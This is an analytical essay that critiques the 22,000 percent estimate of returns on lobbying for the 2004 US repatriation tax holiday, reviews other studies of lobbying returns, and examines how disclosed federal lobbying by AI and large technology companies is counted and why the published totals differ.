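# Returns on corporate lobbying and the growth of AI industry lobbying

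## How the 22,000 percent figure was calculated and what it leaves out

Lobbying is paid contact with lawmakers or officials to influence laws, rules or government decisions. The best-known estimate of what companies gain from it comes from three University of Kansas professors. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) studied a tax break that the US Congress passed in 2004. They found that companies that lobbied for it gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000 percent.

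Journalists and researchers have repeated the number ever since. When large companies began to lobby for a second tax break of the same kind, the Center for Public Integrity, in *Wealthy corporations with a trillion dollars stashed offshore lobby for a ‘holiday’* (2011), cited the return on the first one as a reason. People now use such findings to explain why AI companies' lobbying budgets are rising fast, arguing that companies lobby more because lobbying returns more than almost any other use of their money. Whether the number supports that argument depends on how it was calculated.

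### Lobbying, disclosure reports and returns

US law treats lobbying separately from election spending. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists file reports with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives. Organisations report what they spent on federal lobbying, lobbying firms report what they earned, and both list the issues they lobbied on. Each report gives one dollar total for all the issues, so anyone who wants to know what a company spent on a single bill has to estimate it.

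The return on lobbying is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost:

Return (%) = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost × 100

A company that spends $1 million on lobbying and gains $3 million has a return of 200 percent. The cost is easier to measure than the benefit, which is the difference between what the company has after lobbying and what it would have had without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, which is called the counterfactual.

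### The 2004 tax holiday

In 2004 the United States taxed its companies on profits from anywhere in the world, at rates of up to 35 percent. A company did not owe this tax on most profits of a foreign subsidiary until the subsidiary paid them to its American parent, a step called repatriation, so many companies left the money abroad.

The American Jobs Creation Act, signed on 22 October 2004, created a repatriation tax holiday, a temporary low tax rate on foreign profits brought home. For one tax year, a company could deduct 85 percent of the dividends it received from its foreign subsidiaries. It paid 35 percent tax on the remaining 15 percent, which made the effective rate 5.25 percent. The deduction covered only dividends above the company's average over a five-year base period, and was capped at the greater of $500 million or the profits its accounts showed as permanently invested abroad.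 According to *Tax Cuts on Repatriation Earnings as Economic Stimulus* (Marples and Gravelle, 2011), a Congressional Research Service study, 843 of roughly 9,700 eligible corporations used the holiday and brought home $312 billion at the low rate.

Alexander and her co-authors chose this law because they could measure how much it saved individual companies, which most researchers studying lobbying returns cannot do. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders cannot see what a change in tax law saves a given company, and the savings are usually spread over many years. Under this law, the whole benefit fell in a single tax year and was large enough that listed companies generally disclosed it in their audited financial statements.

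### The arithmetic

An April 2009 blog post, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*, reproduces the authors' summary of their steps. They found 496 companies that reported using the holiday. Of these, 476 disclosed the amount they brought home, the tax they paid on it or the tax they saved, and together they accounted for $298 billion. The authors identified 93 of the companies as having lobbied for the low rate. Those 93 brought home $208 billion, saved $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying.

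The tax holiday cut the rate from 35 percent to 5.25 percent, a reduction of 29.75 percentage points. On $208 billion, that saves $61.9 billion, which is within about one percent of the published estimate of $62.5 billion. Dividing $62.5 billion by the $282.7 million spent on lobbying gives a saving of $221 for each dollar spent. Subtracting that dollar leaves a net gain of $220, or 22,000 percent.

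| | Companies that lobbied | Other companies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 93 | 383 | 476 |
| Profits brought home | $208 billion | $90 billion | $298 billion |
| Tax saved, at 29.75 percent | $61.9 billion | $26.8 billion | $88.7 billion |
| Lobbying cost in the study | $282.7 million | none | $282.7 million |

The authors collected the cost figures by hand from the Senate's lobbying database, the Federal Election Commission and company annual reports. Mazza explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that they had counted all of these companies' tax-related lobbying in the period, not just their work on the 2004 Act. Mazza therefore called the estimate conservative, which is fair as far as the cost is concerned, because overstating the cost understates the return. Almost all the doubts about the figure concern the benefit.

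The study also contains a regression, a statistical method for estimating how two quantities move together while holding others fixed. Companies that lobbied brought home more money, even after controlling for industry, size, profitability, liquidity and growth prospects. Industry and size best predicted the amount, while profitability and cash on hand did not predict it. Alexander and colleagues regard their results as "compelling evidence" that lobbying has a positive return, but the regression is weak support for that because none of the controls measures how much profit a company was holding abroad. A company with billions there had more reason to lobby for the holiday and more money to bring home once it passed, so the same correlation would appear even if the lobbying had not changed any votes.

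### What the companies would otherwise have paid

The $62.5 billion is the difference between tax at 35 percent and tax at 5.25 percent on the same money. But the companies were not going to pay 35 percent on it. They could defer the tax by leaving the money abroad, and mostly they did. Marples and Gravelle put these companies' normal repatriation rate for profits at little more than 4 percent.

If a company declines to bring money home at a 35 percent tax rate but does so at 5.25 percent, having the money at home is worth at least 5.25 cents on the dollar to it, but less than 35 cents. After the 5.25 cents of tax, its gain is between zero and 29.75 cents. The study uses 29.75 cents for every dollar. If the true gains were spread evenly across the range, the average would be half as large, the 93 companies would have gained about $31 billion, and the ratio would be about 110 to 1. These figures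 are only an illustration, because nobody knows how the gains were actually spread.

There are also arguments for the higher number, and the bottom of the range is no more plausible than the top. Deferral postpones a tax without cancelling it. Marples and Gravelle describe one theory in which the tax is inevitable once the capital is abroad, so a company gains nothing by waiting and the holiday relieved it of a real debt. Shaviro (2008) recalled in *That didn't take long* that tax experts had doubted this, because they thought companies with so many legal ways around the tax might not want to pay even 5.25 percent. The response was far larger than they expected, and some companies borrowed money to take part. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2009), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, also found signs of "roundtripping", in which a parent company sent new capital to its foreign subsidiaries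 while they paid out their old profits. This left the company with much the same money abroad, now free of the American tax, which makes sense only if it expected to pay the tax one day.

Foreign tax credits lower the saving further. The United States let a company subtract the tax it had already paid to a foreign government from its US tax bill. Dharmapala and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $100 abroad and pays $20 of tax there. Bringing the money home would normally cost it another $15 in US tax, but only $2.25 under the holiday. The saving is $12.75, less than half of the $29.75 implied by the difference in rates. The total effect is uncertain because companies could choose which profits to bring home and most of the money came from low-tax countries, where there was little foreign tax to credit.

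The official estimate of what the holiday cost the government is $3.3 billion over ten years, far less than $62.5 billion. *The 2004 Corporate Tax and FSC/ETI Bill* (Brumbaugh, 2006), another report for Congress, takes this figure from the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the revenue effects of tax bills. Treating it as the companies' gain would lower the ratio to about 12 to 1. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011) describes the $3.3 billion as tax that corporations avoided.

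Treating the government's loss as the companies' gain is a mistake in the other direction, because the two are different quantities. The Joint Committee assumed that about $100 billion would have come home without the law. On that money, the Treasury lost what the companies saved, which is nearly $30 billion at the full difference in tax rates. The rest would have stayed abroad, so the Treasury gained 5.25 cents on each of those dollars. The companies gained on them too, or they would not have brought them home. The official estimate subtracts the Treasury's gains from its losses and does not measure the companies' gain. It is also disputed. In a study presented by NDN, a Washington think tank, the economists Robert Shapiro and Aparna Mathur estimated that the same holiday raised $23.5 billion over ten years.

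### Companies that gained without lobbying

Any company with profits in a foreign subsidiary could use the low rate, whether or not it had lobbied. The 383 companies outside the lobbying group brought home about $90 billion and, by the study's method, saved about $27 billion without paying for lobbying. Economists call such companies free riders. A few may have paid for lobbying in ways the study did not detect. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes two coalitions that pushed for the tax holiday, one with more than fifty multinational companies and the other with more than thirty.

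The 221 to 1 ratio doesn't measure what a single company gains from its own lobbying, because a company can free ride on the lobbying of others. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion, a ratio even better than the average. If it had spent nothing while the other 92 companies carried on, the law would very probably have passed anyway, and Lilly would have saved the same $2 billion. Its spending slightly raised the chance of passage, which may have been worth only a small part of that sum. A company deciding whether to lobby needs to know how much its own spending would add.

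For the companies as a group, the correction raises the ratio above 310 to 1, because if lobbying produced the law, it also produced the savings of the companies that did not lobby. Later writers have confused the two calculations. *The Market for Political Influence*, a paper on the economic cost of lobbying, pairs the 22,000 percent with savings of $88.6 billion, which is almost exactly 29.75 percent of what all 476 companies brought home. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the 2009 figure as covering every company that used the holiday, but it covers only the 93 that lobbied.

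### How much of the law was due to lobbying

Lobbying deserves credit for the entire saving only if the tax holiday had no chance of passing without it, which is hard to believe given the history of the Act.

The Act began as a way out of a trade dispute. Since 1971 the United States had given its exporters a series of tax benefits, and European governments had objected to each one as an illegal subsidy. The World Trade Organization ruled against the latest in January 2002, and in March 2004 the European Union began to impose tariffs on American goods, starting at 5 percent and rising by a point each month. Congress had to repeal the benefit, which would bring the Treasury about $50 billion over ten years, and lawmakers wanted to return the money to business through other tax cuts. Chen and colleagues argue that until then budget deficits and war spending had left little room for corporate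 tax relief. By the summer of 2004, according to Mondaq's *Repatriation Provisions in FSC-ETI Bill*, the House and the Senate had each passed a bill that included the repatriation holiday, and the leaders of both chambers supported it.

Lobbying may still have mattered a good deal. Exporters without much profit abroad wanted the money to go to a tax cut for production in the United States, and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers expected no substantial economic benefit from the holiday. Somebody had to make the case for it. But some business tax cut was coming in any event, and what the lobbyists could influence was mainly its contents. (The domestic producers got their tax cut too, at an estimated cost of $76.5 billion over ten years.)

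The return depends heavily on how much lobbying raised the holiday's chance of passing. If it raised the chance by ten percentage points, the expected benefit is a tenth of $62.5 billion, and the return drops from 22,000 percent to about 2,100 percent. Nobody knows the actual increase, but the 93 companies needed only about 0.45 percentage points to break even, because $282.7 million is 0.45 percent of $62.5 billion. There is therefore a strong case that lobbying for this law paid, but little support for any particular rate of return. Chen and colleagues, using a different method on the same law, found a return nearly an order of magnitude lower.

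### A law chosen because it passed

A study like this one could not have examined a failed bill, because a failed bill saves nobody any tax. KALW (2012), a public radio station in San Francisco, introduced the research by calling the 2004 law "so simple, so lucrative" that economists could at last track the return. The simplicity and profitability that made the law good to study are poor reasons to think it typical.

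Later lobbying for the same tax break failed. Companies sought a second holiday in the economic stimulus bill of early 2009, but the Senate voted it down. They tried again in 2011 through a coalition named the Win America Campaign. In a registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, one of its lobbying firms described it as a "coalition of businesses focused on the passage of repatriation legislation". Its members included Cisco, Google and Microsoft, as well as Apple, which had also lobbied for the first holiday, and Pfizer, which had brought home the most money under it. An opponent told reporters that the plan had looked "unstoppable" in Congress at one point in 2011.

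The campaign failed. House Republican leaders declined to attach the holiday to a payroll tax bill at the end of 2011, and the campaign wound down in the spring of 2012 after more than a year and $760,000 in spending, a return of minus 100 percent (Treasury & Risk, *Repatriation Tax Break Effort Ends*, 2012). Unlike in 2004, no trade dispute was forcing Congress to rewrite the tax code and freeing money for business tax cuts, and some Republicans wanted to use the profits held abroad to help pay for a wider tax reform. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Cost of Proposed Corporate Tax Holiday Soars* also reports that the official cost estimate rose from $3 billion for the 2004 holiday to $29 billion for the 2009 proposal and $79 billion for the 2011 one, as companies shifted more profits abroad.

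The $760,000 understates what companies spent on the second attempt because it leaves out their own lobbyists. The Center for Public Integrity counted 58 companies and organisations that listed repatriation in their disclosure reports for the first nine months of 2011. They spent at least $71.2 million on all their lobbying, and if a tenth of that went to repatriation, the cost was over $7 million. Adding this failure to the 2004 success still barely changes the average return. Even if all $71.2 million had gone to repatriation, the combined return on the two campaigns would be about 177 to 1.

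So the failed campaign does little to weaken the figure as a description of repatriation lobbying. The figure is misleading when applied to lobbying in general, because most efforts don't have $62.5 billion at stake and nobody has added up the losses. Mazza did not apply it that broadly. When the study came out, The Christian Science Monitor reported him as saying that nobody knows whether such a return is the norm, because it is usually impossible to estimate what lobbying directly brings in.

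## What other studies of lobbying returns find

Economists have also estimated the return on lobbying for university grants and energy laws, re-estimated the return for the 2004 tax holiday, and looked for effects of lobbying on share prices. Their results range from less than zero to thousands of percent. Much of the spread comes from how they estimated what would have happened without the lobbying.

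### The tax holiday again, company by company

The 2009 study added up the savings of the companies that lobbied and divided the total by what they spent on lobbying. Chen and colleagues instead compared 511 US companies to see whether those that spent more on politics brought more money back to the US. All had foreign operations, at least five years of history before Congress took up the law, and a political action committee (a fund that collects donations from employees and shareholders and passes them to candidates).

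To isolate spending on the tax holiday, they measured how much each company's lobbying spending rose between the Congress of 2001–2002 and the Congress of 2003–2004, which passed the law. But, as with the 2009 regression, companies with large profits abroad had reason both to lobby harder and to bring home more. They tried to solve this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through lobbying. They used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the company had donated the most in 2001 and 2002. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut, because the ally already favours one.

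The first regression predicts each company's increase in spending from the ally's ideology and the company's finances. The second tests whether companies with higher predicted spending brought home more money relative to their assets. For a median-sized company, with about $5.1 billion in assets, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings.

Chen and colleagues call this an upper bound because they counted only the increase in spending during one Congress. Earlier spending may also have helped, and including it would lower the return. When they used total lobbying in 2003 and 2004 instead of the increase, the saving fell to $7.21 million per $1 million. There is also a statistical reason to prefer the lower number, because an instrument is useful only if it really shifts lobbying. The regression behind the $32.35 million failed a test of this, scoring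 2.79 against a pass mark of 8.94, while the one behind the $7.21 million passed with 39.59.

Part of the gap between these results and the 2009 figure comes from Chen and colleagues' allowance for foreign tax credits, not from instrumental variables. At the median foreign tax rate in their sample, 25.59 percent, the holiday saved a company about 8 cents on each dollar it brought home, rather than 29.75 cents. At 29.75 cents, their $32.35 million would be about $120 million, more than half the 2009 ratio.

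The design also can't measure how lobbying affected the law's chances of passing, and no instrument can fix this. The low rate was open to every company, so any lobbying that helped to pass the law helped all 511, and comparing them with one another can't reveal a benefit they all shared. Lobbying also couldn't increase the profits that a company already held abroad. The regression might pick up some influence on the law's details, such as the cap on how much a company could bring home at the low rate.

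The result may simply reflect which companies had the most to gain. The study controlled for the share of assets held abroad and for growth in foreign income, but not for the stock of untaxed foreign profit. For example, if technology companies tended to have both large foreign profits and liberal allies, the instrument would give the same result even if lobbying had achieved nothing.

### University earmarks

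Free riding is less of a problem when the benefit goes to a single recipient, as with an earmark, which is a sum that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) estimated what universities gained by lobbying for earmarks. Universities suit this kind of study because, as charities, they may not run political action committees, so their lobbying is easier to separate from other political activity.

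A university may lobby more because it already expects an earmark, which again makes it hard to separate cause from effect. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), a review of research methods, explains how the earmark study dealt with this. The study used as its instrument the overhead rate, which is the amount a university may add to a research grant for general costs. Universities negotiate this rate with government agencies, not with the politicians who write earmarks. A higher rate should lead a university to lobby more, but should not bring it earmarks directly. The second assumption may not hold, because universities with expensive laboratories may have high overhead rates and also be natural candidates for earmarks.

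From 1997 to 1999, lobbying had no detectable effect on a university's earmarks unless its senator or representative sat on one of the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills. With a senator on the Senate committee, the average lobbying university received $11 to $17 in earmarks for each dollar it spent on lobbying. With a representative on the House committee, it received $20 to $36.

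These are average returns, which divide all the benefits by all the spending. The marginal return is what one more dollar would bring, and it can be much lower. Suppose a university spends $100,000 on lobbying and gains $1.4 million, but another $10,000 would bring only another $10,000. Its average return is $14 per dollar, yet it has no reason to spend more. De Figueiredo and Silverman could not reject the hypothesis that universities with a committee member lobbied until another dollar of spending would bring only one more dollar.

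Most universities with a committee member did not lobby, which is surprising if each dollar spent would have returned $11 or more. They may have expected less. De Figueiredo and Richter point out that if groups don't lobby because they would gain nothing from it, the returns of those that do overstate the value of lobbying in general. The economist Karam Kang adds that the earmark study ignored competition between universities and implicitly assumed that a university that did not lobby would get no earmarks. Its estimated return therefore includes money that some universities would have received without lobbying.

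### Energy policy

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) collected the 538 energy policies proposed in Congress in 2007 and 2008, including both the 45 that became law and those that did not. Kang also collected the lobbying on these policies by four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

Disclosure reports don't show what a company spent on each policy, so Kang built a mathematical model of lobbying as a contest. In the model, each policy has some chance of passing without lobbying, and each coalition gains or loses a certain amount if the policy passes. The coalitions decide whether to lobby and how much to spend, taking their rivals' reactions into account. Kang then looked for the values that best reproduced which policies passed, which coalitions lobbied on them and how much each coalition spent in total.

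On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only about 0.05 percentage points. Where both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their effects cancelled out. Yet the average return was over 130 percent, because so much money was at stake.

The coal coalition's figures show how this can happen. Kang estimated that the average policy was worth $802 million to the coalition, which spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on. The coalition would therefore break even if lobbying raised its chance of getting the outcome it wanted by 0.036 percentage points, or about one in 2,750. An increase of 0.09 points would be worth about $720,000, a return of nearly 150 percent after costs, which is close to Kang's estimate of 146 percent for coal.

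More money would not have bought much more influence. By Kang's estimates, a lone supporter who spends $66,000 raises a policy's chance by at most 0.017 points, and one who spends $3 million, about 45 times as much, raises it by at most 0.050 points. Opponents get more for their money, since $3 million spent against a policy can cut its chance by up to 1.2 points. That difference disappears when Kang uses another formula for how spending affects the odds. But according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying on a 2009 climate bill was also significantly more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose from the bill.

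Kang's assumptions guarantee part of the result. The coalitions in the model lobby only when they expect to gain more than they spend, so the average return could hardly have come out negative. They also spend until the last dollar brings back one dollar, so the marginal return is zero by assumption. The size of the average return depends on policy values that Kang inferred from the coalitions' behaviour. There is some support for these values in the 27 policies that authorised a stated amount of government spending, mostly on renewable energy. They authorised $736 million on average, close to Kang's estimate of $770 million for policies directly affecting the renewables coalition.

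The study covers only policies formally introduced in Congress, so it excludes lobbying that keeps a proposal from being introduced. Such lobbying could be worth a great deal.

The estimates in the table are percentage returns after subtracting the cost of lobbying. The studies differ in setting as well as method, so method can't explain all of the decline in returns from the top of the table to the bottom.

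| Study | Subject | Average or estimated return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday, 93 companies | 22,000% | Credits lobbying with the whole law |
| Chen and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday, 511 companies | 3,135% on added spending, 621% on total spending | Every company got the low rate |
| de Figueiredo and Silverman | University earmarks | 1,000–1,600% with a senator on the committee, 1,900–3,500% with a House member | Assumes no earmarks without lobbying |
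| Kang | 538 energy policies | Over 130% | Assumes coalitions lobby only when it pays |

### What investors think lobbying is worth

Other researchers compare what investors pay for companies that lobby and for similar companies that don't. If lobbying is profitable, the companies that lobby should be worth more, but the evidence on this conflicts.

*Determinants and Effects of Corporate Lobbying* (Hill, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) examined listed US companies from 1998 to 2011 and found that shareholders value lobbying, particularly at companies whose political action committees had not given to election campaigns. The companies that lobbied spent $1.01 million on average.

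Lee and Lincoln (2020), in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, found the opposite for 1998 to 2015. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, averaged 1.85 for companies that lobbied and 2.85 for those that did not. The negative relationship remained when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, and when they used a method designed to separate the effect of lobbying from the characteristics of companies that choose to lobby.

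Companies that lobby are unusual, so comparing them with other companies can easily mislead. In Lee and Lincoln's sample, they earned an average of $788 million a year, against $38 million for the others. Borghesi and Chang (2015) found in *The determinants of effective corporate lobbying* that, once they accounted properly for size, lobbying looked like managers spending shareholders' money for their own purposes. But a low valuation does not prove that lobbying did harm, because a company may start to lobby when a new regulation threatens its profits. Lee and Lincoln also cite a study by Borisov, Goldman and Gupta in which limits on lobbying reduced the value of companies that had lobbied before.

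Even a reliable effect on share prices would be hard to convert into a return on lobbying. A company that lobbies in one year has about a 90 percent chance of lobbying in the next, so its share price may reflect the value of many years of lobbying. Dividing that value by one year's spending would exaggerate the return.

*Follow the Money* (Grotteria, 2023) found that shares in companies that lobby heavily return 6 to 8 percent a year more than shares in companies that lobby little. This is a return on money invested in shares, not on lobbying spending. Grotteria explains the higher return as compensation for risk. Lobbying helps a company win government contracts and protect its profits, but rivals can lobby to take them away, and a tax rise or other government action hurts a company more when it has more to lose.

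Investors accept this risk only if the shares are cheap enough. If a share will be worth $110 in a year, on average, an investor who wants a 10 percent return will pay $100 for it, while one who wants 17 percent will pay only $94. A lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. It could also help explain why Lee and Lincoln found lower valuations among companies that lobby. Grotteria acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish compensation for risk from mispricing in studies of this kind, so some of the premium may be a gain that investors failed to foresee.

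### The Tullock puzzle

If lobbying is so profitable, companies should spend more on it until an extra dollar no longer brings in more than a dollar. Yet US corporations report spending only about $4 billion a year on lobbying, while the government policies and contracts at stake are worth trillions. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to this kind of mismatch in 1972, and the question of why firms spend so little on politics when the returns look so high is called the Tullock puzzle.

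In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that most campaign donors give to take part in politics, not to buy policy. Giving rises with income, as spending on ordinary pleasures does, and it had not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in over a century. Only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. When Ansolabehere and colleagues controlled for differences between legislators and between their constituents, they found little relationship between contributions and votes. If contributions don't produce the policies, the enormous apparent return on them isn't real.

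This answer fits lobbying less well, because companies pay for lobbying out of their own funds and few would do so for pleasure, though their managers might. The gap between average and marginal returns is a better explanation. If the first few meetings achieve most of what lobbying can, a company can earn a high average return on a small budget and still have no reason to spend more. Free riding also keeps budgets down. Kang suspects that access is limited as well. At returns above 130 percent, lobbyists could charge their clients far more than they do, which suggests that the market for lobbying does not work like an ordinary one.

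In their research review *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) argue that the usual figures miss much of what companies do to gain influence. Their own total includes politically motivated charity, the value of hiring former officials, and the votes of a company's employees, as well as lobbying and campaign contributions. For large listed US companies in 2015 and 2016, it averaged $7 million, or about 0.05 percent of revenue. The median was $2.6 million, while the median chief executive was paid $9.9 million. The largest item is employees' votes, which they valued at about $146 each, so not all of the total is money that companies spent. The total also leaves out threats, though a company that can credibly threaten to fund a politician's challenger may get its way without spending anything.

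Emery and Faccio (2025) studied personal connections, which are only one part of lobbying. They found that when a regulator moves from a federal agency to a company, the value of the company's contracts from that agency almost doubles in the following year. The hire may not have caused the whole increase, because the company might already have expected to win more contracts when it hired the regulator.

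Bombardini and Trebbi conclude that lobbying itself has a small effect on policy but brings companies substantial returns. They cite Kang for both points, so their conclusion does not independently support Kang's estimate. Their broader measure of political activity reduces the Tullock puzzle but does not solve it, because large companies typically spend 5 to 10 percent of revenue on research or on marketing, at least a hundred times their total political spending.

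## How much AI companies spend on lobbying and how to count it

The argument that high returns explain the growth of AI lobbying depends on AI companies lobbying much more than they used to. Companies whose main business is building AI models are doing so, but the large technology companies, which still do most of the lobbying, have barely increased their spending. Published totals for the same year differ more than twentyfold, depending on whose lobbying they include.

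### Fast growth from a small base

Four years ago, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group in Washington. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Nvidia designs the chips that many AI models run on. The table compares their federal lobbying with that of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Dashes mark omitted figures, not zeros.

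| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | just under $3 million | $2.22 million | in the total below |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | – | $3.1 million | $3.53 million | in the total below |
| Nvidia | – | $640,000 | $4.9 million | about $2.6 million | in the total below |
| These three together | – | – | about $11 million | about $8.3 million | $7.5 million, probably overstated |
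| Meta | – | – | $26.29 million | $13.1 million | $5.9 million |

OpenAI's lobbying spending grew almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, according to the website PowerMap (2026), and by about 70 percent in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. The company spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June, it had spent more than in all of 2025. Nvidia's spending jumped to nearly eight times its 2024 level in 2025 and held steady in the first half of 2026.

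Percentage increases like these can be small in dollars when a company previously spent little on lobbying. Anthropic's spending rose 344 percent in the first quarter, or by about $1.2 million, while Meta spent $7.1 million in total over the same three months.

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). It was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But the $19 million it spent in the first nine months of 2026 is slightly less than three-quarters of its 2025 total. Google spent roughly $6.5 million and Microsoft roughly $5 million in the first half of 2026, about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian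 summary of a Financial Times report.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the growth in Issue One's lobbying total, which covers 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations. The group spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from $38 million a year earlier. (The subheading of the analysis dates the spending to April to June, but $230,000 a day comes to $41.8 million only over six months.) According to Digi.no's summary, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending over the same period and OpenAI nearly doubled its own. Together they added a little over $3 million of the group's $3.7 million increase, though they account for only about a seventh of its spending. Spending by the rest of the group grew by around 1 percent.

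### What each total covers

Totals for AI companies' lobbying spending in 2025 depend on which companies and work are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million, or about $11 million with Nvidia included. Issue One's total for eight large companies was $71 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the total for the top technology and AI companies at more than $100 million. The largest figure, almost $130 million, comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) and covers AI-related work for all kinds of clients.

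The company totals are too broad because they include lobbying on issues other than AI. This matters little for Anthropic, whose whole business is AI, but a great deal for Meta and Microsoft. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and encryption, and nobody outside the company knows how much of its $26.29 million went to AI. Microsoft's list of issues in early 2026 included tax, digital trade and software patents.

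The total also depends on which companies are counted. Judging by the company figures that make it up, Issue One's 2026 total excludes Amazon, which spent $17.89 million in 2025, more than any technology company except Meta. Issue One has also changed which organisations it counts. Minkin (2025), writing for Issue One, reported $50 million for seven companies in the first nine months of 2025, while the 2026 total covers 11 companies and their trade associations, so the two are not directly comparable. The 10 percent increase avoids this problem because Issue One compared the same organisations in both years. However, the first version of the count, Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), gave an increase of 8 percent because TikTok's American joint venture had not yet filed its report for $740,000.

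Sources also disagree on Google's lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026. Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google. Issue One may have included reports from Alphabet's other subsidiaries. The two sources agree on Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, counts lobbying by subject instead of by company. It found that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier. This count includes lobbying that company totals miss, but much of it comes from outside the AI industry and some of it opposes what AI companies want. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists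 more than $1 million in 2025, an amount that Bloomberg Government says rivals Nvidia's.

That comparison is odd, since Nvidia reported $4.9 million. It makes sense if Bloomberg Government counts only fees paid to outside lobbying firms, or only spending it attributes to AI. If it counts only outside fees, the $130 million leaves out the salaries of companies' own lobbyists, and adding that figure to the companies' totals would count some money twice.

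Some of the growth in AI-related lobbying may also come from relabeling existing work. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who used to lobby on technology policy has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. A firm that did the same work for the same fee in 2023 and 2025, but mentioned AI only in its 2025 report, would add to the apparent growth.

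Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts lobbyists instead of dollars, and found more than 3,500 working on AI, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working on any issue for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Most of Public Citizen's 3,500 must therefore work for other clients.

The number of lobbyists shows how widely interest in AI has spread, but it is a poor measure of effort, because a lobbyist who raises AI at one meeting counts as much as one who works on nothing else. One Mehlman Consulting lobbyist who represents Meta has more than 140 clients, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc* on the tracker contributions.fyi. Headcount and spending also don't always change together. Meta had 86 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures in Fortune (2026), and 86 again in the second, but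 its spending fell from $7.1 million to $6 million.

### Counting the same dollar twice

A company with its own registered lobbyists must include in its disclosure report the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. If a company spends $600,000 on its own lobbyists and $400,000 on an outside firm, it reports $1 million and the firm reports $400,000. Adding the two reports together gives $1.4 million, which counts the $400,000 twice.

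This probably happened in the count for the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Issue One's figures for the second quarter are $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, or $4.42 million in total. POGO's total is 38 percent higher, close to the excess in the example above.

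The gap began before the third quarter of 2026, so a late or corrected filing in that quarter probably doesn't explain it. POGO counted about $37 million from the start of 2024 to September 2026, including $29.5 million before the third quarter of 2026. The other published figures for that earlier period add up to no more than about $23.5 million, even with a generous allowance for Anthropic in 2024. The persistent gap suggests that POGO used a different method, most likely adding outside firms' reports to the companies' own. A breakdown of POGO's total by filing would confirm or rule out this inference.

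Published figures for Anthropic's lobbying spending also conflict. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million in the fourth, or $2.28 million for the half-year. Axios gives $3.1 million for the whole year. If Anthropic's spending then nearly tripled from its first-half level to $3.53 million, it must have spent at least $1.18 million in the first half, which leaves at most about $1.9 million for the second. The Examiner also counts $210,000 for 2023, while Issue One dates the start of Anthropic's lobbying to March 2024. Both could be right if Anthropic hired outside firms before it registered its own lobbyists.

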